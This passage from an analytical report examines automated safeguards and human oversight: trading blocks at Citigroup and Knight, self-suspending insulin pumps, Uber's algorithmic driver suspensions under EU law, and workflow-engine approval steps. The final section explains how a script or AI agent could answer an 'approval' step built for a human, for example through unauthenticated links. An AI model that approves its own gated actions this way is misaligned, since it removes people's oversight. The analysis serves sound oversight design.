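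The hard blocks worked better, although Citigroup had set them very loosely. One cancelled any order above $2 billion for a single company's shares, more than 30 times the value of the entire basket the trader intended. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled all 349 orders.

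Turning every soft block into a hard one could obstruct a bank's ordinary business. London's soft limit for a basket was $100 million, but the client deal behind this trade exposed the bank to more than $1 billion. It is more sensible to warn traders about unusual orders and reserve hard blocks for absurd ones. The regulators' figures come from a single failure, and they don't show how often soft warnings had led traders to correct a mistake.

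After the trader's second click, several people could still have stopped the sale. The trading system issued 284 alerts about very large orders, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave. The covering team usually monitored clients' orders and did not pass the alerts on. As European share prices fell, its members phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices that the system had suspended an order. That team sent an email at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale, and followed it up four hours later.

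The trader found the error at 9.07, 11 minutes after the order went in, when a risk screen showed that Citigroup had sold far more than it should have. After several attempts, the trader cancelled everything at 9.10. By then an index of European shares had fallen about 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The software that carried out the sale also limited the damage, though nobody had designed it to do that. It split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the problem.

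### How the rules divide the work

US and British rules both rely mainly on software to stop bad orders and hold people accountable for how well it works. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that systematically prevent erroneous orders, including duplicates, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Having a person watch a screen is not enough to meet this requirement, and the SEC found that Knight had relied on tools that could not block an order.

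The same rule requires people to review the controls at least once a year and the chief executive to certify that the controls comply. Knight's reviewers confirmed that its existing controls worked but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a violation, even though the wording was a drafting error.

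Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

The regulators fined Citigroup under British rules that require trading systems to have suitable limits and to prevent erroneous orders. Firms must also test and monitor these systems. The FCA criticised both the missing hard blocks and the people who failed to react to alerts. The PRA added that Citigroup had tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. The PRA had been criticising the bank's trading controls since 2018.

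None of these rules requires a person to approve each order. They are closer to the permissive reading of Article 14, in which people set the rule, check its results and revise it. In practice, people can also intervene in individual cases. Citigroup's monitoring staff could release orders that the software had suspended, and the trader could cancel the basket.

### When a pause needs no human caller

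The 2010 pause had three features that made a human caller unnecessary. Its trigger was fixed and easy to measure, because an exchange records the prices of its own trades, whereas a Patriot battery had to infer what was flying towards it. The pause left the market in a safe state. It also ended by itself after five seconds, so nobody had to notice and reverse a mistaken pause. A false alarm therefore did very little harm, and CME could use a trigger as sensitive as half a per cent. A person would have been too slow to call this pause, because the price fell the last six points in about a second.

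These features justify letting software call the pause, but they don't guarantee that the pause will be enough. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2.51 p.m., nearly six minutes after the pause, and prices rose only because buyers had returned. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of a committee that advised the US regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

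A halt is also less safe when many other halts are in force. Stopping one fund for a few minutes does little harm if traders can still see the prices of everything it holds. In August 2015, the halts often left traders without those prices, which they needed to end the halts. Nobody could have found this weakness by testing the rule on one stock at a time.

Someone also needs to be responsible for reviewing fixed triggers. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a share if its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the mistyped order, the system suspended only eight orders. It would have suspended more at 5 per cent, and Citigroup restored that threshold four days later.

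Even a correct reject can do harm if the person who deals with it sees only part of the trade. In May 2018, Citigroup's London arm placed matching orders to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares in one company at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. With no matching sale, the purchase of two million shares drove up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

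## Insulin pumps that suspend themselves while the patient sleeps

Some insulin pumps stop delivering insulin when a sensor under the skin measures low glucose. As with CME's five-second trading pause, software triggers the pause and it ends automatically, but the person it protects is often asleep. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. A pump gives them a small, continuous flow, plus larger doses at meals. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. With too little, glucose rises and acids called ketones can build up, which may lead to dangerous ketoacidosis.

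According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011), the body's defences against low glucose are weaker at night, and low readings that last two to four hours may lead to seizures. An alarm is little help to someone who sleeps through it or has already lost consciousness.

### From sensor reading to suspension

The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015), a review by the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes how one such pump, Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, works. The sensor sends the pump a new glucose value every five minutes. If the value is at or below a threshold, the pump sounds an alarm and a siren and suspends insulin delivery, and what happens next depends on the patient.

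| Patient's response | Insulin delivery | Next possible suspension |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops for two hours, then resumes | Four hours after delivery resumes |
| Accepts the suspension | Stops for two hours, then resumes | As little as five minutes after delivery resumes |
| Cancels the suspension | Continues at the programmed rate | 5 to 60 minutes later, as the patient has chosen |

The patient can also cancel at any time during the two hours. The software is most restricted when nobody answers, because it then can't suspend insulin again for four hours, even if glucose is still low. This limit makes sense because a faulty sensor could otherwise leave a sleeping patient without insulin all night. A patient who keeps accepting can have one suspension after another.

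Patients choose the threshold themselves, with advice from their doctor or nurse, and can switch the function off. On the 530G, the threshold can be anywhere from 60 to 90 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of fluid (mg/dL). On a later model, patients can set up to eight limits for different times of day, according to MiniMed's help page *Low sensor settings*, so someone who fears night-time lows can choose a higher limit for those hours. Setting the threshold in advance is what Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement, and the patient also has a live switch when awake. The pump stores 90 days of history, so the patient can see what it did overnight and revise the threshold.

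The FDA approved automatic suspension only for times when the user cannot respond to the alarm. A patient who is awake should check the reading with a finger-prick test and treat low blood sugar, normally with sugar. MiniMed warns that the blood sugar of people who rely on the suspension instead may stay low for longer. The FDA also advises against pump therapy for anyone who cannot see or hear the pump's alarms, so it does not treat automatic suspension as a replacement for a person who can respond.

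### The ASPIRE In-Home trial

The main test of threshold suspension was ASPIRE In-Home, a randomised trial funded by Medtronic and reported in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013). It enrolled people aged 16 to 70 with type 1 diabetes who had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week run-in. For the next three months, 121 patients used a pump that could suspend itself and 126 used a pump and sensor without that function, and all of them knew which pump they had.

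Patients with the suspending pump averaged 1.5 night-time episodes of low glucose a week, against 2.2 in the control group, or 31.8 per cent fewer. The trial's main outcome measure, which combined how far glucose fell in each episode with how long it stayed low, was 37.5 per cent lower with the suspending pump. Between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., 6 per cent of these patients' readings were below 70 mg/dL (about 36 minutes a night), compared with 10 per cent in the control group (about an hour).

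Average glucose hardly changed. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly the previous three months, differed by 0.05 percentage points between the two groups, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 0.4. Four patients had severe hypoglycaemia, all in the control group, but four cases are too few to show whether the function prevents it, and only one began in the middle of the night.

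In the same trial, 43 per cent of night-time suspensions ended within five minutes and about 20 per cent ran for the full two hours. This pump did not restart early by itself, so someone must have ended the shorter suspensions, presumably the patient or a person nearby. Choudhary, Shin and colleagues (2011), in *Insulin pump therapy with automated insulin suspension in response to hypoglycemia*, had seen something similar among 31 adults, who ended two-thirds of their daytime suspensions within ten minutes. These cancellations show that patients used their power to override the pump, but not that the pump was wrong to stop, because a patient who has woken up and eaten has good reason to restart the insulin.

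When nobody intervened, glucose rose slowly after the pump suspended insulin. In the two-hour night suspensions, average glucose was 66 mg/dL at the start and stayed below 70 for the first hour. It had reached 93 when delivery resumed and 169 two hours after that. The pump restarted on a timer, and in a third of cases glucose was still below 70 at that point. Two hours later, 4 per cent of readings were below 70 and 26 per cent were above 200, which is too high. Bergenstal and colleagues did not know whether the patients had eaten in the meantime.

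### Suspending before glucose is low

A pump that waits for glucose to reach the threshold can shorten a low but cannot prevent one, so later pumps suspend insulin based on predicted glucose. *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes* describes one such system, Basal-IQ from Tandem Diabetes Care, which stops insulin when it predicts that glucose will drop below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. It restarts insulin as soon as the trend reverses, and it can suspend delivery for at most two hours in any two-and-a-half-hour period.

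In the PROLOG trial, 102 adults and children with type 1 diabetes used this predictive system for three weeks and an ordinary pump with a sensor for another three, in random order. medwireNews' *Predictive insulin-suspend algorithm cuts hypoglycemia without consequent hyperglycemia* (2018) reports that their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.1 per cent of the time with the predictive system and 4.5 per cent without it. That is about 20 minutes less per day, a relative reduction of 31 per cent.

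Prediction makes each suspension harder for the patient to check, because the glucose reading on the screen may still be normal when the pump acts. But a wrong prediction does less harm if the pump restarts once glucose stops falling. Medtronic's *SmartGuard low management suspend quick reference* tells users of the company's predictive pumps that they can resume insulin manually at any time, and that the pump always alerts them when a suspension reaches two hours, even if they have turned off the other alert for resuming insulin.

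### Pumps that choose the dose

Suspension is the simplest kind of automated insulin delivery. In guidance from 2012, the FDA distinguished it from systems that adjust insulin when glucose approaches an upper or lower limit, and from systems that continually adjust insulin to bring glucose towards a target. A pump that can only suspend delivery leaves the patient to programme the background flow and order the mealtime doses, and its software can reduce that insulin but cannot add to it.

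*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) explains that most commercial systems now raise as well as lower the background flow of insulin, but users still have to announce their meals. People often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter it, which worsens their glucose control after eating. Fully automated systems try to do without these announcements.

The evidence on full automation is promising but comes from small trials. *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) describes Pancreas4ALL, in which 16 adolescents at a residential camp used an open-source dosing program for three periods of three days each. They entered exact carbohydrate amounts in one period, roughly described each meal in another and gave the program no meal information in the third. In each period, they spent an average of 80 to 83 per cent of the time in the healthy glucose range, and there were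 no serious adverse events. The trial was too small to detect modest differences between the methods.

Researchers in Cambridge tested full automation in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reports that the patients spent 53 per cent of their time in the target glucose range during 20 days on the automated system, compared with 38 per cent during 20 days of conventional treatment. They also spent slightly less time with low glucose. One patient had severe hypoglycaemia during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running.

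### A doctor's approval for every dose

AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, uses a "smart insulin pump" as a worked example in its guide to Article 14. The system proposes the next dose, and a doctor validates or adjusts it using the patient's blood readings. The patient then refills the pump with the approved amount and administers it. AESIA worries that a physical fault could distort the readings, so that the system proposes a harmful dose and the patient takes it without a doctor checking it. AESIA invented the example for teaching, not as a specification for a real device.

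A pump that adjusts insulin throughout the day could not work if a doctor had to approve each change. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day for each patient, and a change might be needed after any of them, at any hour. While waiting for the doctor's answer, the pump must either continue at the old rate, which may be too high, or deliver nothing to a patient who depends on insulin.

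Requiring approval for a suspension would defeat its purpose, because insulin would keep flowing into a patient whose glucose was already low until someone responded. With the patient asleep, a doctor would have to be awake to approve it. The doctor would probably develop approval fatigue, since each pump in the ASPIRE trial suspended itself about twice a day.

AESIA's example covers only doses, and there is a good case for treating suspensions differently. Nobody can take insulin back once the pump has delivered it, and a large overdose at night could cause the very hypoglycaemia that suspension is meant to limit. People usually have several hours to notice and correct a mistaken suspension. Sherr, Palau Collazo and colleagues (2013), in *Safety of nighttime 2-hour suspension of Basal insulin*, simulated such mistakes by stopping the background flow for two hours on random nights, and found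 this safe even when glucose was not low. Arkin's team similarly preferred a governor that could err only by not firing. A regulator could therefore require a doctor's approval for unusual doses and still let software suspend delivery on its own.

The difference is one of degree, because a patient with type 1 diabetes is safe without insulin only for a limited time. Bergenstal and colleagues found similar average blood ketone levels in both groups and no ketoacidosis. The FDA was more cautious about the same trial, noting that ketones were more common among patients with the suspending pump and that their glucose tended to run higher. It feared that people with poorer control than the trial's patients might be at greater risk, but still concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the risks. In one patient, the two-hour limit that makes the stop safe failed because of a fault, and four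 suspensions lasted between 4.7 and 6.8 hours. The patient came to no harm, and the fault was later fixed.

The trials of fully automated systems also count against requiring a doctor to approve every dose, since patients did well without that approval. But the trials are too small and short to show how often these systems make rare, dangerous mistakes. AESIA's concern about a faulty sensor is reasonable, but a maximum dose built into the pump would address part of it without requiring a doctor to approve doses overnight.

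### Glucose readings and the patient's control

Trials of these pumps mainly measure health outcomes. A 2023 review, *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, found 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension with 1,130 participants. Ten of the studies were randomised. Manufacturers funded five and supported three others in kind. Low glucose was the main outcome in seven of the eight studies that reported primary results. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* lists the usual safety measures, which include average glucose, time spent with glucose too high, ketones and ketoacidosis.

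None of these outcomes shows whether the patient is in control. A pump with a fixed threshold and no cancel button might do just as well in such a trial, even though the patient could neither set the rule nor override it. The ASPIRE researchers also gave patients questionnaires on quality of life and fear of hypoglycaemia, and found no difference between the groups, but these questionnaires don't measure control either. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* (2025) comes closer, because it draws on interviews with teenagers about living with a fully automated system. They could press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the dosing stronger or weaker, though the researchers told them not to do so routinely.

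ASPIRE does not give the pump's miss rate or false alarm rate either. The researchers judged the suspensions by readings from the same sensor that triggered them, with no independent blood test. If the sensor missed a low, the pump did not stop and the researchers did not count an episode. In earlier tests, this type of sensor had differed from blood measurements by 13.6 per cent on average, which would be about 10 mg/dL at a glucose level of 70 mg/dL. The FDA therefore accepted that the function reduced low sensor readings but drew no conclusion about hypoglycaemia itself.

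Even so, a pump's trigger is much easier to check than most. It depends on one measured quantity, and a patient who doubts the reading can compare it with a finger-prick test within minutes. A program that decides whether an AI agent's command is dangerous has no such quantity to measure, so the pumps' good results are weak evidence that software can make that decision well.

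## Driver accounts suspended by fraud-detection software

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Ola use software to look for drivers who cheat. A driver cannot restart a suspended Uber account the way a patient who disagrees with an insulin pump's suspension can restart the pump. When a company pauses or closes an account, it protects itself and its passengers, but the driver stops earning at once. The pause is therefore not a safe state for drivers, and a false alarm can harm them.

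EU data protection law restricts decisions of this kind when software makes them alone. Uber has argued that its staff reviewed the software's fraud flags before permanently closing accounts, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much a person must contribute to the decision.

### The Uber and Ola judgments

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases against Uber and Ola. A group of London drivers had brought the cases with the support of a trade union (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. The other two concerned requests for information about the companies' algorithms, including those that matched drivers with passengers and calculated fares.

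Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of them received a message that did not say what they had done wrong. Uber said that its ERAF software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision under internal protocols that required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's summary of the first court's ruling, *March 2021*, adds that the two had to agree. As described, this was a strict check, since either reviewer could have prevented the closure.

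The Court of Appeal was not persuaded that human review had been meaningful for the three drivers who had received no details. Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* places the risk team in Kraków. It also notes that there were no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court therefore treated the decisions as fully automated, reversing the first court's ruling on this point. WageIndicator's summary ends by saying that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, but that contradicts both its own account of the reasoning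 and the other reports.

The remaining driver lost. Uber said its staff had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview does not prove that the reviewers had open minds, but it gives them information the software lacks. For example, a driver might explain that a suspicious detour avoided a closed road.

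Uber lost because it could not show what the Kraków reviewers had contributed, though the court did not find that they had never opened the files. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore needs records of what they examined and how often they disagreed with the software.

Ola's software gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile". Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023) reports that Ola used both in automated decisions about work and pay. (The title is misleading, since the rulings concerned data rights.) A fraud score can harm a driver who is never suspended. If the software offers fewer trips to drivers with high scores, a driver may never learn that there was a decision to challenge, and no reviewer receives a case to approve or reject.

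Both companies refused to explain their algorithms, saying this would reveal trade secrets, and Uber added that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. The court found that a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate, because they could have given partial information. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber did not comply in time. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

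### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), reads this as a prohibition in principle, so a driver does not have to object first. The article covers any software, so a decision made by hand-written fraud rules can breach it as easily as one made by an AI model.

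Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. To prevent abuse, European regulators' guidelines, which Metikoš cites, require that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of the algorithm applies only to fully automated decisions, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed also lost the claim to an explanation. Metikoš thinks this reading is too narrow, since people have the same interest in an explanation when an algorithm strongly influenced a human decision. Austria's regulator had taken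 the broader view in 2020.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA declined to give the details and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

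The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed one and the bank did not know how the score worked. Baum and Laux cite the judgment to show that what the law counts as a "decision" need not be the step where a person acts.

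The judgment matters for any chain of programs that ends in a human click. Suppose one program gives a driver a fraud score of 93 out of 100, another turns every score above 90 into a recommendation to close the account, and an employee clicks "confirm". Nothing happens without the click, so Baum and Laux would call it a gate, however routine it is. But if the employee looks only at the recommendation, the score probably already counts as the decision in law.

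That conclusion extends SCHUFA slightly, because the judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another. But it would be strange if Article 22 applied when a bank relied on an outside score and not when Uber relied on its own software. The Amsterdam court had reached much the same result eight months earlier by asking what the reviewers contributed.

### Reviewers who add nothing

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined such arrangements in its 2025 paper on human oversight. It considers oversight meaningful only if the person improves the system's decisions, so being present or having the last word is not enough. The paper does not interpret the law, but it identifies several mistaken assumptions that are relevant to cases like Uber's.

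A decision can be effectively automated even when a human supervises the process. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a program called HART to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program's recommendation. The Supervisor mentions the term "quasi-automation" for this, and recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and oversee it accordingly. For a ride-hailing company, this would mean treating the fraud software as the real decision-maker until there was evidence that the reviewers made a difference.

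The people involved in an automated decision may also lack the authority to change the outcome. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm worked. A fraud reviewer who is only allowed to confirm that the software applied its rules correctly is in a similar position.

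The Supervisor also rejects the idea that people and machines necessarily do better together. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people. Better fraud software could therefore leave reviewers with less to contribute, which is awkward for a law that relies on human review. Review can still be useful, because a reviewer who speaks to the driver may learn something that would change even a perfect program's answer.

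Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that makes a system look safer by mentioning a human in the loop. They point out that the GDPR encourages this by attaching rights to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company that adds a person may avoid the duties that come with those rights, while outsiders learn little about what the person does. They suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. They suspect humanwashing where the person has no evident effect, and Uber's defence failed for roughly that reason.

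Their test could be unfair to a careful reviewer of accurate software, who would seldom have reason to disagree. Baum and Laux make a related point about people who watch a system and deliberately leave it alone, but would have stopped a faulty output. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful or agrees automatically. A company could tell the two apart by planting false accusations among the real ones, similar to AESIA's "forced error" mode. It could then report the share that its reviewers caught, which would be stronger evidence than a written protocol.

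Many laws offer people a human review after software has made a decision. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found such a right in 12 of 19 policies that restrict fully automated decisions. This right doesn't help people who don't know about it, and a survey by the Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. A suspended driver who asks for a review earns nothing from the app while waiting.

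### The fine for temporary suspensions

The 2023 judgments involved closed accounts. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million in a case that included temporary suspensions. The fine followed complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. It was the second-largest GDPR fine at the time, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026).

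Uber's software suspended drivers on suspicion of taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also acted on low passenger ratings. The French data protection authority (CNIL), which cooperated in the investigation, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the suspensions were automated decisions because no human took part, and that they affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver cannot earn. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation, and says that Uber has since stopped the practice.

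Uber is appealing. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. The authority found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, which Uber denies. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021. That figure excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many lost income through false alarms.

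If the decision is upheld on appeal, a company cannot defend an automatic suspension merely by promising that a person will look at the case before the suspension becomes permanent. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at these suspensions first.

### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of a newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end the account of a person who works through a digital platform, or any other decision that is equally harmful to them. It makes no exception for short suspensions. The directive is much stricter about who decides than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires a human decision in each case only for remote biometric identification.

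The platform must also give the worker written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees. This matters for Uber drivers in the Netherlands because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that they were independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*).

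A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. If a state is late, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company such as Uber, but Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

The directive does not define how much the human reviewer must do. A platform could have an employee confirm each suspension with one click and claim to comply, which would raise the same dispute as the Kraków reviews. But Article 10 requires platforms to ensure that the people who oversee their systems have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, so a reviewer who could only approve suspensions would not be enough.

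Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus, a companion to the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amendment would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also specify that a company may decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. That could help a platform argue that automatic suspension is necessary for its contracts with drivers. The amendment was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026, and PPC Land believes the analysis would have been different under the new text. The directive's requirement for a human decision would still apply to platform workers.

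### A short pause followed by a human decision

Platforms have good reasons to act quickly. *FareShare* (2025), a paper on a tool that helps US drivers contest deactivations, lists passenger safety, background checks and account verification as common causes at Uber and Lyft. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, the next passenger may get into the car before a reviewer opens the file. An impostor using someone else's account may be just as dangerous. Fraud is less urgent, because a platform can refund a passenger who has paid for a detour, but a driver determined to cheat could still complete many trips in a day.

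A possible compromise is to let software pause a driver's account for a short, fixed period while a person decides whether to continue the suspension. The pause would expire by itself, as an insulin pump's does after two hours, so the company would have to find a reviewer in time or let the driver return to work. If the account instead stayed blocked until someone reviewed it, a backlog would lengthen every wrongful suspension, and the company would have little reason to hire more reviewers.

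Suppose that a platform has 100,000 drivers, of whom 100 commit fraud in a given week, and that its software misses 10 per cent of the fraudulent drivers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would catch 90 fraudulent drivers but also pause 999 honest ones, so about 11 in 12 of the paused drivers would be innocent. A reviewer who confirmed every pause would do far more harm than good, even though the software is right about 99 per cent of all drivers.

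The platform would have 1,089 cases a week to review, or about one every nine minutes around the clock. At 15 minutes per case, two or three reviewers on duty could normally keep up, with more needed at busy times. Speaking to each driver would take longer, but the 2023 judgment suggests that these conversations are the most convincing evidence of a real review.

The compromise is better for drivers than an open-ended suspension, but its legal position is weak. In its defence in the 2026 case, Uber described a similar system, with brief automatic suspensions and a human decision before any permanent one. The Dutch authority still imposed the fine. A pause of a few minutes might not affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but no ruling has settled how short it would have to be. The directive is harder to satisfy, because even a short pause suspends the account and software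 would be making that decision.

| Arrangement | If the reviewer is late | Article 22 of the GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software suspends until a person reviews | Driver stays suspended | Dutch authority fined Uber for automatic suspensions | Prohibited |
| Software pauses briefly and a person may extend | Driver returns to work | Unsettled for very short pauses | Apparently prohibited |
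| Software alerts a person, who may suspend | Driver keeps working | Permitted if the review is meaningful | Permitted |

The arrangement that best fits both laws has software flag the account and a person on call decide whether to suspend it. If reviewers were always on duty, a report of drunk driving could go to the front of the queue and reach one within a minute or so. Even that delay would carry some risk, and a reviewer so rushed would probably follow the software. A platform could reduce the danger by having the reviewer make only the urgent decision and a different person hear the driver's side soon afterwards.

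Suspected fraud rarely requires an immediate suspension. Software could withhold the fare for the disputed trip while a reviewer contacts the driver, who could keep working. A small, temporary hold would probably be less harmful than a suspension, so it might fall outside the directive's requirement for a human decision. A platform could hardly argue this if it withheld a week's earnings.

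## Workflow engines: approval steps that a program can answer

If a company wants a person to decide before its software suspends a driver or pays an invoice, it has to build that decision into the software. Many companies use a workflow engine, a program that runs a business task as a series of steps and passes data from one step to the next. These engines often include a "human approval" step, which stops the workflow until a reply arrives. In Baum and Laux's terms, this step is a gate, but a program may be able to open it because the engine usually checks that the reply is valid, not that a person sent it.

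### How a workflow waits for an answer

n8n, a tool for connecting business applications, has a general-purpose pause that shows the basic mechanism. According to n8n's *Wait*, it works as follows:

1. When the workflow reaches the pause, the engine moves its data into a database.
2. The engine generates a web address that belongs to this run of the workflow.
3. The workflow sends the address to someone, for example by email, or to another service.
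4. When a web request reaches the address, the engine reloads the data and continues.

The person who builds an n8n workflow chooses whether a request to resume it must carry a password or another credential, and can choose "None". The builder can also restrict which internet addresses may send the request, which n8n describes as limiting "who (or what)" can resume the workflow.

LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents, lets programmers add a similar pause. According to LangChain, the company behind it, the function `interrupt()` saves the agent's state and suspends the run indefinitely. To resume it, the caller supplies the ID of the paused run and a value, such as True to approve or False to reject. Developers can specify the format of the reply, and LangGraph then rejects any reply that doesn't match. This checks the reply's content but not its sender, so a program could fill in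 a field for the approver's name as easily as a person could. The application built around LangGraph has to do any checking of the sender.

An approval step can also go wrong when a person answers it. LangGraph reruns the current step from its beginning after a pause, so if a developer puts a payment before the request for approval, the payment may go out twice. Elastic, a search and security software company, has a workflow product in which a rejection alone does not stop the workflow. According to Elastic's *waitForApproval*, the step finishes successfully with the value `approved: false`, so the builder must add a condition that prevents the next action. By default, the step fails if nobody replies within 24 hours.

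AI agents and their tools also request input through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, lets a tool's server send the user a question through the application they are using. It forbids servers to request passwords or payment credentials through an ordinary form, but it "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so the server relies on the application to put the question to a person. Developers have proposed a similar mechanism for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to the applications where people use them.

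### Links, accounts and people

n8n's default approval buttons are links, and anyone who has the link can respond. A digital signature stops people from altering the link, but n8n's *Approvals* acknowledges that "n8n can't tell who clicked". The step's output contains only the decision and the time.

A newer version, still in preview, puts the buttons inside the messaging service Slack. n8n verifies that the reply came from Slack, checks that the responder is on a list of approvers, and records the responder's ID, name and email address. If someone who isn't on the list clicks, the workflow keeps waiting. But if the builder leaves the list empty, anyone who can see the message can approve, which in a Slack channel means every member.

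Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows* describes several ways to answer an approval step, including a form in the company's web interface, a programming interface that lets software send the answer, and Slack links that work without signing in. Answering through a link takes only one web request containing a token and `approved=true`. Elastic's *Resume a workflow execution from an external link* defines `approved` as indicating "whether a human reviewer approved" and gives a sample command that any script could run.

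Elastic advises against using these links for destructive or hard-to-reverse workflows, and administrators can switch them off. Even with the links off, a program with the right credentials can still reply through the programming interface. Elastic's log has a `respondedBy` field, but when a reply comes through a link that works without signing in, that entry cannot be based on a login.

Stricter products check that the reply is valid and also identify the account that sent it. Identifying the account is better evidence that a person replied than possession of a link, but it is not proof, since people can give scripts and AI agents access to their accounts.

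### Approvals that nobody meant to give

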